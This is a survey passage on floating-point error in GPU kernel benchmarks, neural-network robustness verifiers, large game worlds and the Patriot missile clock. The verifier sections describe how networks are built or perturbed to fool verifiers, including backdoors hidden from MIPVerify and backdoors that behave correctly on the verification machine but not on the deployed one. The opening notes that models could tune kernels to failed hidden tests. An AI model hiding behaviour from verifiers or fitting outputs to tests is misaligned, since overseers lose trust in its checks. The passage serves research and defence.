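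The tolerance often hides a loss of precision. Suppose a kernel calculates a float32 answer correctly and then rounds it to float16. For answers between 0.25 and 0.5, the rounding error is at most 1.22 × 10⁻⁴, while KernelBench's float32 test allows at least 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. Smaller answers pass more easily, so the test cannot detect this rounding in any answer below 0.5. Lin and colleagues set their tolerances by running the reference program repeatedly. Their test system also analyses the submitted code for known tricks, which can catch changes that comparing outputs misses.

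Lower precision is sometimes legitimate. Neural networks often work well with 16-bit numbers, and some of Nvidia's tasks require 8-bit or even 4-bit formats. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ but still allowed kernels to mix precisions. A benchmark has to specify which formats a kernel may use, because otherwise any format accurate enough to pass the tolerance check is allowed.

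A kernel that switches to float16 may also overflow on inputs that the test doesn't include. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that KernelBench draws only five random inputs, all of the same shape. The paper proposes a test that varies the shapes and number formats, compares the results with a float64 calculation, and looks for NaN and infinity in 16-bit outputs. In a collection of 24 kernels, this test caught all 9 faulty ones and passed all 15 correct ones. The collection was built for the experiment, so these figures do not show how common such faults are.

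Agarwal and colleagues report no kernel that passed by returning NaN. KernelBench's test uses PyTorch, which treats NaN as a mismatch by default. A hand-written comparison may let NaN pass.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests that transform the inputs in four fixed ways. According to the paper, these tests could lose their value if a model learns which ones its kernel failed and gets another attempt, because it could then adjust the kernel to those inputs without fixing the fault.

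## Neural networks proved safe over the reals and fooled in floating point

Tests cover only the inputs that someone runs, so researchers also use verifiers to try to prove that a neural network has some property for every input in a region. The property is usually robustness, meaning that no input within a distance ε of x changes the network's answer. Robustness matters because attackers can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image in ways no person would notice. Most of these proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic. Several groups have found inputs at which the floating-point run contradicts the proof, even for networks that nobody had tampered with.

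### What a robustness verifier proves

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. For any input near x, the margin is the score of the class predicted at x minus the highest score of any other class. A network is robust at x if the margin stays positive for every input within distance ε of x. Some verifiers measure distance by the largest change to any pixel, and others use Euclidean distance.

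A complete verifier always reaches a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes gives no answer. MIPVerify, a complete verifier that Vincent Tjeng and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), rewrites the network as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The only difficult part is ReLU. If its input a lies between −c and d, with c and d positive, the following constraints force its output y to equal max(0, a):

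y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ dz, y ≤ a + c(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1

With z = 1 they give y = a, and with z = 0 they give y = 0. A solver then finds the smallest margin in the region. If that margin is positive, the network is robust at x.

This reasoning is sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding can break it in two places. The network rounds when it calculates its scores, so a margin that is slightly positive in the real-number model can come out negative. MIPVerify's solver, the commercial program Gurobi, also rounds because it works in float64, so MIPVerify can be wrong even about the real-number model. Completeness increases the risk, because a complete verifier certifies inputs right up to the point where the smallest margin reaches zero.

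### Searching at the edge of the certified region

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify at exactly that point. They trained two small networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. An attacker could change each pixel's brightness, measured from 0 to 1, by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

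The attack needs an image that MIPVerify barely certifies. Such an image always exists because the smallest margin around an image changes continuously with the image. The margin therefore passes through every small positive value on any path from an image where it is positive to one where it is negative. Jia and Rinard followed such a path by dimming a test image. They called the verifier repeatedly to find two brightness factors less than 10⁻⁷ apart, where MIPVerify certified the brighter image and rejected the darker one.

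They then looked for the image with the smallest margin near the brighter image. They used MIPVerify to try to prove that the margin was always above some threshold τ, and adjusted τ until the proof just failed. MIPVerify then returned a counterexample to the stricter claim, an image whose margin was within about 10⁻⁷ of the smallest possible.

The last step used the actual network. Rounding alone made the scores fluctuate irregularly when one pixel changed by a millionth or less. Jia and Rinard added random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of the image, kept each change that lowered the computed margin, and made up to 1,000 passes. If the margin became negative, the network had misclassified an image inside a region that MIPVerify had certified.

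They tried this on 32 images from each collection with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases:

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
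| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains its high counts. In 18 of the 82 cases, the image from MIPVerify already fooled the network without any random changes. Many failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time before it found a point with a tiny margin.

These results disprove the certificates, but only for images that Jia and Rinard dimmed to a very precise level. An ordinary photograph would rarely fall so close to the limit of what the verifier would certify. The attack therefore matters mainly when an adversary can choose both the image the verifier certifies and the altered version.

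Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its estimates are too conservative to certify images that are barely robust. To fool it, they had to build a network with weights they chose themselves. One unit's output is always 0 in real arithmetic, but its input comes as close as possible to being positive. The network compares that unit's output with 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that the unit never switches on, but it had first merged the earlier layers into one, which is valid only in exact arithmetic. In floating point, rounding switched the unit on and changed the network's answer in all five implementations.

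### A network with a hidden branch

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, made the difference between proof and program much larger. Their simplest network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and calculates

A = max(0, x − ½)
B = max(0, 1 + σA), with σ below −2
C = max(0, ωB − ω + 1), with ω around 10¹⁷

The network outputs the first class if C is 1 and the second if C is 0. Up to x = ½, A is 0 and B is 1, so C is ω − ω + 1 = 1. Just above ½, B falls slightly below 1, and because ω is so large, C drops to 0. Each class therefore covers half the inputs.

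The network adds the 1 last, so it computes (ω − ω) + 1, which correctly gives 1. A solver that adds the 1 earlier computes (ω + 1) − ω, which is 0 in float64 for every ω in the experiment. The solver therefore finds C to be 0 everywhere and misses the first class. In this attack, the running network agrees with the real-number model, and the verifier's result is wrong for both.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any valid input had a different class from x = 0.75. They tested 500 values of σ with each of 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, using three solvers. Half of the valid inputs have a different class, but MIPVerify found none in any test. A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the average weight needed is only about 2.1. The disguised networks fooled MIPVerify every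 time when ω was above 2⁵⁴, and at least 92% of the time at 2⁵⁴.

They then used the trick as a switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds 1 to the digit it would otherwise output, with 9 becoming 0. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests do not trigger the backdoor. An attacker who may change pixels by 0.1 can trigger it on any image, so the verifier should have found a counterexample for every image. It found one for 4.38% of images, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

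The backdoor was easier to find by running the network. A standard gradient-based attack found it for more than 30% of images, and another attack found it for more than 90%. Both rates fell below 3% when the trigger was a pattern over nine pixels, about half of them bright and the rest dark.

The proposed defence is to multiply every weight by a random factor within 10⁻⁹ of 1 before verification. The two large weights then typically differ by millions instead of cancelling. If the difference is positive, C is large for small x in any order of addition, and the verifier detects the branch. If it is negative, C is always 0 and the backdoor no longer works. Each happens about half the time, so one can repeat the check with new noise, or approve and deploy the altered network instead of the original. The noise left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. When the backdoor survived the noise, verification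 detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

This defence is easy to apply but specific to this attack. Zombori and colleagues used float64. In float32, a factor within 10⁻⁹ of 1 would round to 1 and leave every weight unchanged, so the noise would have to be larger. The defence also does not address Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify, which used an ordinary network.

Preliminary tests fooled three other verifiers. One of them, RefinePoly, declared 33 of 980 images safe when none were. It combines a solver like the one in MIPVerify with DeepPoly, a method designed to account for rounding. A fourth verifier, ReluVal, gave the right answer, but Zombori and colleagues found other signs of unreliable rounding in its code.

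### Certified radii that are slightly too large

Some certifiers return a distance instead of a yes or no. For a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x + b, the certified radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

This is the exact distance from x to the boundary between the classes, so any computed radius R′ larger than R is wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, move a distance R′ from x straight towards the boundary and then test thousands of neighbouring floating-point inputs. Unlike Jia and Rinard, they start from unaltered test images.

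Computing the distance between the original and altered inputs also involves rounding, so they used two tests. The lenient test accepts an attack if the computed distance is at most R′, while the strict test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance to be at most R′. With a correct certifier, the attack success rate would be 0% throughout.

| Target | Success, lenient test | Success, strict test |
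|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with many inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Ordinary small network, integer-programming verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |

The drop from 23.24% to 0.16% suggests that many of the altered images were actually slightly outside the certified radius. The same may be true of the 15.83% for the ordinary network, so the evidence that rounding breaks certificates for real test images is weaker than it first appears.

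Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small, fixed safety margin from each radius cannot work, by constructing linear classifiers whose computed radius is wrong by about 1,000. With 100 inputs, the radius in their example is about 10¹⁷, where neighbouring float64 numbers are 16 apart. The error is tiny relative to the radius, but far larger than any fixed margin one would be likely to choose. Jia and Rinard likewise reject verifying ε = 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, since nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the difference.

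With interval arithmetic, the certifier can calculate a lower bound on the true radius instead of guessing one. It computes R with outward rounding and returns the lower end of the interval. For the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in both tests. For a larger network, however, a radius that is correct for the real-number model is not enough, because the network still rounds when it classifies.

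### Backdoors triggered by the machine

Even a verifier that allows for the network's rounding may assume the wrong order of addition. Slides from Continental (2026) give an example in float64. Adding 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 2⁵³, because rounding removes each 1. Adding the two ones first gives 2⁵³ + 2. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, done in the second order, gives an interval that contains only 2⁵³ + 2. This interval includes the exact sum but not the 2⁵³ that a machine using the first order would return.

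A network can turn this difference into a switch by subtracting 2⁵³ from the sum, which gives 0 on one machine and 2 on another. It can also detect the precision by computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes how Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity used such detectors to build backdoors that depend on the execution environment instead of the input. The network can behave correctly on the machine used for verification and misbehave on the one used for deployment, and no set of test images run on the first machine would reveal this.

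A verifier therefore has to know the order of operations that the deployed program uses, or cover every possible order. Continental announced two verifiers that cover every order, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, as forthcoming work.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because the order of addition does not affect an exact sum. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values and weights to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that rounding the output to the nearest permitted value removes any error. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, encodes the exact integer operations of a quantized network for a solver. But a network trained in floating point has to be converted first, and the proof then applies to the converted network.

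### Allowing for rounding in the certificate

Other certifiers use a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. They certify x if its margin is greater than Lε, a check that takes milliseconds. L is usually an overestimate, so the slack might also cover rounding.

Murray tested this hope on a certifier that James Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so the only rounding is in the network. On three ordinary float32 networks, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any change of practical interest. At the normal radii, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample.

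He then altered the MNIST network by adding 10⁶ to every unit in its last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but float32 numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so the units lose most of their fine detail, as in Murphy's x + 128 − 128. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another valid image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the networks for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

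A larger L cannot fix this, because rounding can change the score by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Murray's certifier therefore keeps L and adds two bounds on rounding error, one for x itself and one for all the inputs around it:

computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂

The certifier also checks that nothing can overflow. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. It rejected all the false certificates he had found, and certified nothing for the altered networks at the normal radii.

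The effect on ordinary networks varies. The table gives the percentage of test inputs each method certifies. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in float64 to measure its rounding errors, which gives tighter bounds.

| Task | Real arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
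| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certificates, while the 62-class network, which has the same design, loses few. The difference comes from the task, because rounding error grows with the size of the inputs while the required margin Lε grows with ε. The input size is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for the 62-class task.

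There was no loss at float64, but the certifier certified nothing at float16. The worst-case relative error of a sum of n products is roughly n times the unit round-off. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.5 in float16, so the bound allows errors larger than the sum itself. Many accelerators multiply in float16 but add in float32, and Murray leaves the analysis of that arithmetic to future work.

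### Network sizes and competition rules

Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after seconds to minutes of setup per network. He compared it with GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of DeepPoly that also allows for rounding. GPUPoly's float32 analysis verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of five networks. Murray then gave GPUPoly a more generous treatment of rounding, which kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic results on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on the others, at 92 to 547 milliseconds per image. The two tools measure distance differently, so it is fairer to compare the share of its own results that each one keeps than the raw totals.

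Other verifiers for floating-point networks handle smaller networks than Murray's, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. FMIPVerify's tests used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general software verifiers to networks written as ordinary program code. Murray reports that its largest network has 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solved few of the problems. Lipschitz certification under real arithmetic, by contrast, has reached networks with billions of parameters.

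The main competition in the field did not require floating-point soundness in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in the final ranking. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, describe it as sound for floating point. Murray classes five of the other six, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

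The scoring gives tool developers some reason to account for rounding. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the organizers run the proposed counterexample in a standard program, onnxruntime, and its floating-point result decides. But a false proof loses points only if a competitor finds an input that contradicts it, and Murray's searches suggest that such inputs are rare for ordinary networks at normal radii. The check also covers only onnxruntime's arithmetic, so a backdoor that depends on another machine's arithmetic could pass.

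The organizers use the VNN-LIB format for the properties. Version 1.0 did not let users specify the type of number a solver should assume. The format's designers identified this as a source of unsound results and announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025.

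## Game worlds that break down far from the origin

Murray's altered network lost detail because he added a million to its internal values, which left float32 with too few digits for the rest of each value. Much the same happens in a game or simulator when an object travels far from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. Developers usually store positions as distances from that point, often in float32, so the physics becomes less precise farther out.

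### How coarse the coordinates get

For a coordinate between 2^e and 2^(e+1) metres, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2^(e−23) metres apart. Ten kilometres lies between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴ metres, so the gap there is 2⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 1 mm. In float64 the gap is 2^(e−52) metres.

| Distance from the origin | Gap in float32 | Gap in float64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.06 mm | 0.0001 nm |
| 10 km | 1 mm | 0.002 nm |
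| 100 km | 8 mm | 0.015 nm |
| 6,371 km (the Earth's radius) | 0.5 m | 0.9 nm |
| 150 million km (the Sun) | 16 km | 0.03 mm |

A physics engine moves an object by adding a small distance to its position at every time step. Suppose the engine runs 60 steps per second and the object is 100 km from the origin, where the gap between representable positions is 7.8 mm. At 0.2 metres per second, the object should move 3.3 mm per step, which is less than half the gap, so the new position rounds back to the old one and the object never moves. At 0.3 metres per second, it should move 5 mm per step, which rounds up to 7.8 mm, so it travels at 0.47 metres per second.

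Rounding can also change the direction an object moves, because it affects each axis separately. If both horizontal coordinates are near 100 km, an object that should move 5 mm along one axis and 3 mm along the other moves only along the first. *Large world coordinates*, a page in the Godot game engine's manual, warns that players far from the origin may be unable to walk in a straight line.

In a simulated world with its origin at the Earth's centre, a ball dropped near the surface would hang in the air until its speed reached 15 metres per second, enough to cover half the gap between representable positions in one step. That takes about 1.5 seconds, in which a real ball would fall more than 11 metres.

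A speed calculated from two stored positions is unreliable too. At 100 km, each position can be wrong by 3.9 mm, so their difference can be wrong by 7.8 mm. If the positions are a sixtieth of a second apart, the speed can be wrong by 0.47 metres per second.

Rounding disrupts contacts and joints because the engine constantly corrects small errors in them. If a box sinks 1 mm into the floor and the gap between representable positions is 8 mm, the box either stays where it is or jumps 8 mm. It may then fall back and jump again, and appear to jitter. A joint holds two parts together at one point, which the engine calculates from the position of each part. Because the two positions round separately, the results can differ by up to 8 mm along each axis even when nothing has pulled on the joint. The engine then applies a force to close a separation created by rounding.

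In *Accurate Real-time Physics Simulation for Large Worlds*, Kaufmann, Franzin and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in PhysX, a widely used float32 physics engine. They fired two spheres, each 1 unit in diameter, at each other at increasing distances from the origin. The error in the spheres' final positions grew with distance, and beyond about 8 million units they no longer collided. At about that distance, the gap between adjacent float32 values reaches 1 unit, the spheres' diameter. Developers' rules of thumb set a much lower safe limit of 4,000 to 10,000 units.

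### Minecraft's Far Lands

Minecraft generates its landscape as the player explores, so its worlds have no fixed edge. In early versions, a player who walked far enough came to the Far Lands, where a huge wall full of tunnels replaced the ordinary hills. According to Minecraft Wiki's *Infdev 20100327 to Beta 1.7.3* (2010), the wall began 12,550,821 blocks from the centre, and each block is one metre wide. An integer limit caused the wall, not floating-point precision.

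The game's developer explains in ModDB's *Terrain generation part 1* that the generator calculates a density for each point, placing ground where the density is zero or more and leaving air elsewhere. The density comes largely from Perlin noise, a smooth random function that divides space into cells with fixed random values at their corners. To find the noise at a point, a program splits each coordinate into a whole number, which selects the cell, and a fraction, which determines how to blend the corner values.

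One block corresponds to 171.103 cells of the finest noise, according to Minecraft Wiki. The whole number therefore passes the limit of a signed 32-bit integer at about

2³¹ / 171.103 ≈ 12,550,824 blocks

Java turns every number past the limit into the limit itself, so the program uses the same cell for the rest of that axis. The fraction t, which should stay between 0 and 1, now grows by 171 with every block. In the standard version of Perlin noise, the blending weight is 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, which rises from 0 to 1 as t does but is about 8.6 × 10¹¹ at t = 171. The density becomes enormous, positive or negative, and overwhelms the term that normally puts ground below and air above.

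The wall starts at block 12,550,821, three blocks before the noise overflows, probably because the game calculated the noise only at every fourth block and interpolated between those values. A bad value at 12,550,824 would then also affect the three blocks before it. Another noise generator uses one-eightieth as many cells per block, so it overflows about 80 times farther out and produces a second set of Far Lands there.

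According to a user's report on Mojang's bug tracker, Minecraft Beta 1.8 removed the wall by dividing the horizontal noise coordinates by 2²⁴ and keeping only the remainder. This leaves the noise unchanged everywhere else, because standard Perlin noise repeats every 256 cells and 2²⁴ is a multiple of 256.

Players near the Far Lands also saw the landscape shake because of a floating-point fault. Minecraft stored the player's position in float64, where neighbouring values at that distance are only 2 nanometres apart, but its graphics used float32, where they are a whole block apart. Ronlab Wiki's *Java Edition distance effects/Historical effects* attributes the jitter to a loss of precision in rendering, which Beta 1.8 fixed. The same version removed the Far Lands, so the two faults are easy to confuse, but they have different causes. Changing the scale of the noise moves the Far Lands, as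 Ronlab Wiki's *Java Edition Far Lands* illustrates, but would not affect the precision of a float32 position.

The developer did not plan to fix such bugs until players often ran into them in normal play, and he doubted that anyone had ever walked that far. At Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres per second, walking there takes 34 days without a break.

### Kerbal Space Program and the Kraken

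Players of Kerbal Space Program build rockets and fly them between planets, so its developers could not assume they would stay near the origin. In Unity's *Kerbal your enthusiasm* (2013), lead developer Felipe Falanghe called floating-point imprecision an "ongoing battle" that affected nearly every part of the game. When their ships shook apart, players blamed the Kraken, a mythical sea monster.

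The first such failure, described in the Kerbal Space Program Wiki's *Deep Space Kraken*, affected ships in version 0.7.3, which wobbled and sometimes fell apart when they flew too far from the launch site. The developers introduced a floating origin, which keeps the player's ship near the coordinate origin and moves the rest of the world instead. A player's recollection in *How do I stop spinning* (2012) suggests they did this before fixing the more famous Deep Space Kraken.

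The wiki attributes that later failure to speed. At 10,000 metres per second, a ship moves 200 metres in a time step of 0.02 seconds, and adjacent float32 values for its velocity are about 1 mm per second apart. The physics engine rounded each part's position and velocity separately, so small differences appeared between parts that should have moved together. The engine then registered parts as colliding or breaking off.

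Version 0.17 added Krakensbane, which shifts the velocity of the reference frame as well as its origin, so that the player's ship always moves slowly in the engine's coordinates. The Kerbal Space Program Wiki's *API:Krakensbane* lists a default maximum speed of 750, presumably in metres per second. At that speed, adjacent float32 values are 0.06 mm per second apart, 16 times closer together than at 10,000 metres per second.

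Krakensbane transfers the speed to everything else. If the player passed another ship very fast, that ship had the high velocity, and the Kraken could destroy it instead. Writing about the game's sequel in *Developer Insights #10*, Michael Dodd explains that the system also interfered with landings. A capsule 2 metres long that falls at 1,000 metres per second moves 20 metres per step, so it can be above the ground at one step and below it at the next. The engine avoids this by predicting impacts from the capsule's motion. With Krakensbane, however, the capsule is almost at rest and the ground moves up towards it. The game moves the ground without giving the engine its velocity, so the prediction fails. The sequel's developers solved this by making the game switch back to a frame with stationary ground whenever a crash is likely.

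### Remedies and their limits

In *Using a Floating Origin to Improve Fidelity and Performance*, Thorne (2005) named position-dependent shaking and distortion "spatial jitter". He proposed keeping the viewer at the origin and moving the world instead. This takes little computation, but it prevents jitter in only one place at a time. Two players on opposite sides of a planet cannot both be at the origin, so Kaufmann and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for many multiplayer games and military simulations.

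A floating origin also cannot restore digits that rounding has already removed. If a program has stored a position 100 km from the origin in float32, subtracting 100 km gives a small number that is still a multiple of 8 mm. To avoid this, the program has to keep a more precise copy of the position or move the origin before the object gets far away.

Nested local frames give each region its own origin. In the Kerbal sequel, the launch site's position is stored relative to its planet, and the planet's relative to its star. Each offset is still rounded to fit its number format. At 600 km, the planet's radius, adjacent float32 values are 6 cm apart along an axis, and Dodd puts the accuracy of a position on the surface at about 10 cm. That error made landed ships jitter, so the developers added another origin on the surface that follows the player.

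Kaufmann and colleagues divide the world into cubes and simulate each one separately, as if it were at the origin. Objects near a boundary need copies in the neighbouring cubes, because otherwise they would pass through objects on the other side. If the physics is reliable up to a distance r from the origin, a cube and all its neighbours must fit inside a sphere of radius r. With cubes of side L, this 3×3×3 block has a half-diagonal of 3√3L/2, so L can be at most 2r/(3√3). For r = 5,000 metres, this is about 1,900 metres. The method cannot handle an object larger than a cube.

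Switching to float64 is simpler if the whole engine supports it. Epic Games' *Large World Coordinates in Unreal Engine 5* describes how float64 positions raised the engine's default world size from 21 km to 88 million km. Even at that distance, adjacent positions are only about a hundredth of a millimetre apart. But any function that still accepts a float32 number discards the extra digits, so Epic advises developers to check their old code.

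Float64 is slow on many graphics processors. Epic Games' *Large World Coordinates Rendering in Unreal Engine 5* explains that the engine instead represents a position there as the sum of two float32 numbers. For 1.1, the first is 1.1000000238 and the second is −0.0000000238, which cancels most of the first one's error. Arithmetic on these pairs takes considerably more computation than ordinary float32 arithmetic, so Epic recommends working relative to the camera where possible. An older scheme used a tile number and a position within the tile. Its precision varied across each tile, which made moving objects shake before version 5.4.

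Fixed-point coordinates are equally precise everywhere because the program stores each position as a whole number of equal steps. One participant in *Building a New Universe*, a discussion among Kerbal players, suggested 64-bit integers for that game. With steps of 2⁻²⁰ metres, about a thousandth of a millimetre, a signed 64-bit integer can represent distances up to almost twice that between Neptune and the Sun. Addition and subtraction are exact unless they overflow, which usually makes an object that leaves one edge of the world reappear at the opposite edge.

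Multiplication is harder because many physics formulas square distances, and at this step size the square of 3 km is too large for a 64-bit integer. One compromise is to store positions in fixed point, subtract a nearby origin exactly, and pass the small difference to an ordinary float32 physics engine.

### Thousands of robots on one grid

Researchers often train a robot's controller in thousands of simulated copies laid out on one large grid. In a grid of 64 by 64 robots spaced 5 metres apart and centred on the origin, the corner robots are about 160 metres from the origin along each axis. Adjacent float32 values there are 0.015 mm apart, compared with 0.0001 mm at one metre from the origin. This tiny difference can change when a foot touches the ground, and the copies' motions then diverge.

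An older version of *Known Issues* for Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-training library, warns that the same actions from the same starting state can give different results in copies of the simulated environment at different distances from the origin. It suggests putting every copy at the origin and ignoring collisions between them, which may reduce performance by 15–50%. A beta version from May 2026 omits the warning, and Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* discusses hardware and the order of operations but not position. The effect may still remain. In *In Isaac Sim, Iw_hub robot not moves smoothly*, a reply to raman.jeyakumar blamed PhysX's float32 arithmetic when a robot became unstable about 35 km from the origin in version 5.1 of Nvidia's simulator.

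In *Different results based on environment spacing*, the user aart.stuurman reported larger effects in an earlier Nvidia simulator. Robots with their motors off drifted across a flat floor, and the drift varied with their position on the grid. Setting the spacing to zero removed the differences but made the simulation extremely slow. The person who replied said small differences were unavoidable and usually harmless for reinforcement learning, but did not expect the drift, so rounding may not have been its only cause. In *Individual envs are not deterministic*, a discussion started by klinzw, 36 copies with zero spacing still did not always behave identically.

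A controller trained on such a grid has little chance to exploit its position. The same neural network usually controls every copy and receives positions relative to each copy's starting point, so it cannot learn a trick that works only in one corner of the grid. An evolutionary search that tests each candidate in a different copy is more vulnerable, because a mediocre candidate could win if the rounding errors in its copy happened to help it. Retesting the winners at the origin would reveal this.

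Copies that share a grid can also interfere with one another without any rounding error. The *GPU Simulation* guide for ManiSkill, another robot simulator, warns that objects that leave their own area can hit objects in a neighbouring copy.

### Agents that benefited from distance

No agent is known to have raised its score by exploiting the precision of coordinates. The closest documented case is a game-playing program that played moves so far away that its opponents crashed. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin where students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function to choose a square. This made distant squares easy to reach, since an input of 20 gives a coordinate of about 485 million.

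An evolved program won many games by opening with an extremely distant move. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and forfeited. If a program used one byte per square, a move 100,000 squares away along both axes would require at least 10 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. The moves were legal, and the coordinates may have been exact. Like Minecraft's developer, the students had assumed that nobody would go that far.

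Human players have exploited a conversion error in *Super Mario 64*, Nintendo's 1996 game. The game stores Mario's position in float32, but its collision code converts the position to an integer and keeps only the lowest 16 bits. At a coordinate of 70,000, the code therefore checks for a floor at 70,000 − 65,536 = 4,464. This lets Mario stand on invisible copies of the level, which players call "parallel universes". Players have used them to reach places that normally require a jump. Precision loss is not the cause, because float32 numbers near 70,000 are only 1/128 apart.

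An agent could in principle gain reward from rounding error alone. In a float32 world, if an agent 100 km from the origin tried to move slightly more than 3.9 mm in a step, rounding would move it 7.8 mm. If its reward depended on distance travelled, it would get about twice the reward for the same effort. But it would first have to travel that far from the origin, and most training tasks confine the agent to a small area or reset it after a short time. Even the cartwheeling cheetah covered only about 2 km before its simulator stopped, and at that distance adjacent float64 values are less than a trillionth of a metre apart.

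## Patriot, Ariane 5 and the Boeing 787

In 1991, an arithmetic error in an American Patriot air-defence battery grew with the time since start-up, much as the error that makes a spaceship shake in a game grows with distance from the origin. As a result, the radar searched for a missile in the wrong place, and 28 soldiers died. The first Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 787 airliner also had arithmetic faults, and none of the three cases involved an optimizer. Each program worked up to some limit of speed or running time that its users did not know.

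### One tenth in 24 bits

The Patriot system tracks a target by radar. After the first detection, it predicts where the target will be next and processes only the echoes from an area around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system accepts it as a missile. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time between radar pulses.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number. To convert the count to seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1, which has no finite binary expansion, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for the US Congress, blames this conversion in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) but does not print the stored value. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article from July 1992, worked it out from the published clock errors.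 These were 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, and both are very nearly 2⁻²⁰ of the running time. Keeping 23 binary places of 0.1 and dropping the rest gives the same relative error:

0.00011001100110011001100 (binary) = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

The dropped digits are worth about 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, so the error is

3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.343 seconds

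The remaining bit of the register presumably held the sign. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a teaching text, puts the cutoff 24 places after the binary point, but that would give an error of only 0.13 seconds. An exercise in *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) shows that the error after 100 hours would have been even smaller, 0.086 seconds, if the value had been rounded to the nearest 23-place number, which ends in 1, instead of truncated.

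### A partial fix that made the error matter

A clock that is a third of a second slow after four days should not affect tracking, as Skeel points out, because the prediction needs only the time between two pulses. Let the pulses arrive at times t₁ and t₂. If the program makes the same relative error in both, it calculates

t₂(1 − 2⁻²⁰) − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − 2⁻²⁰)

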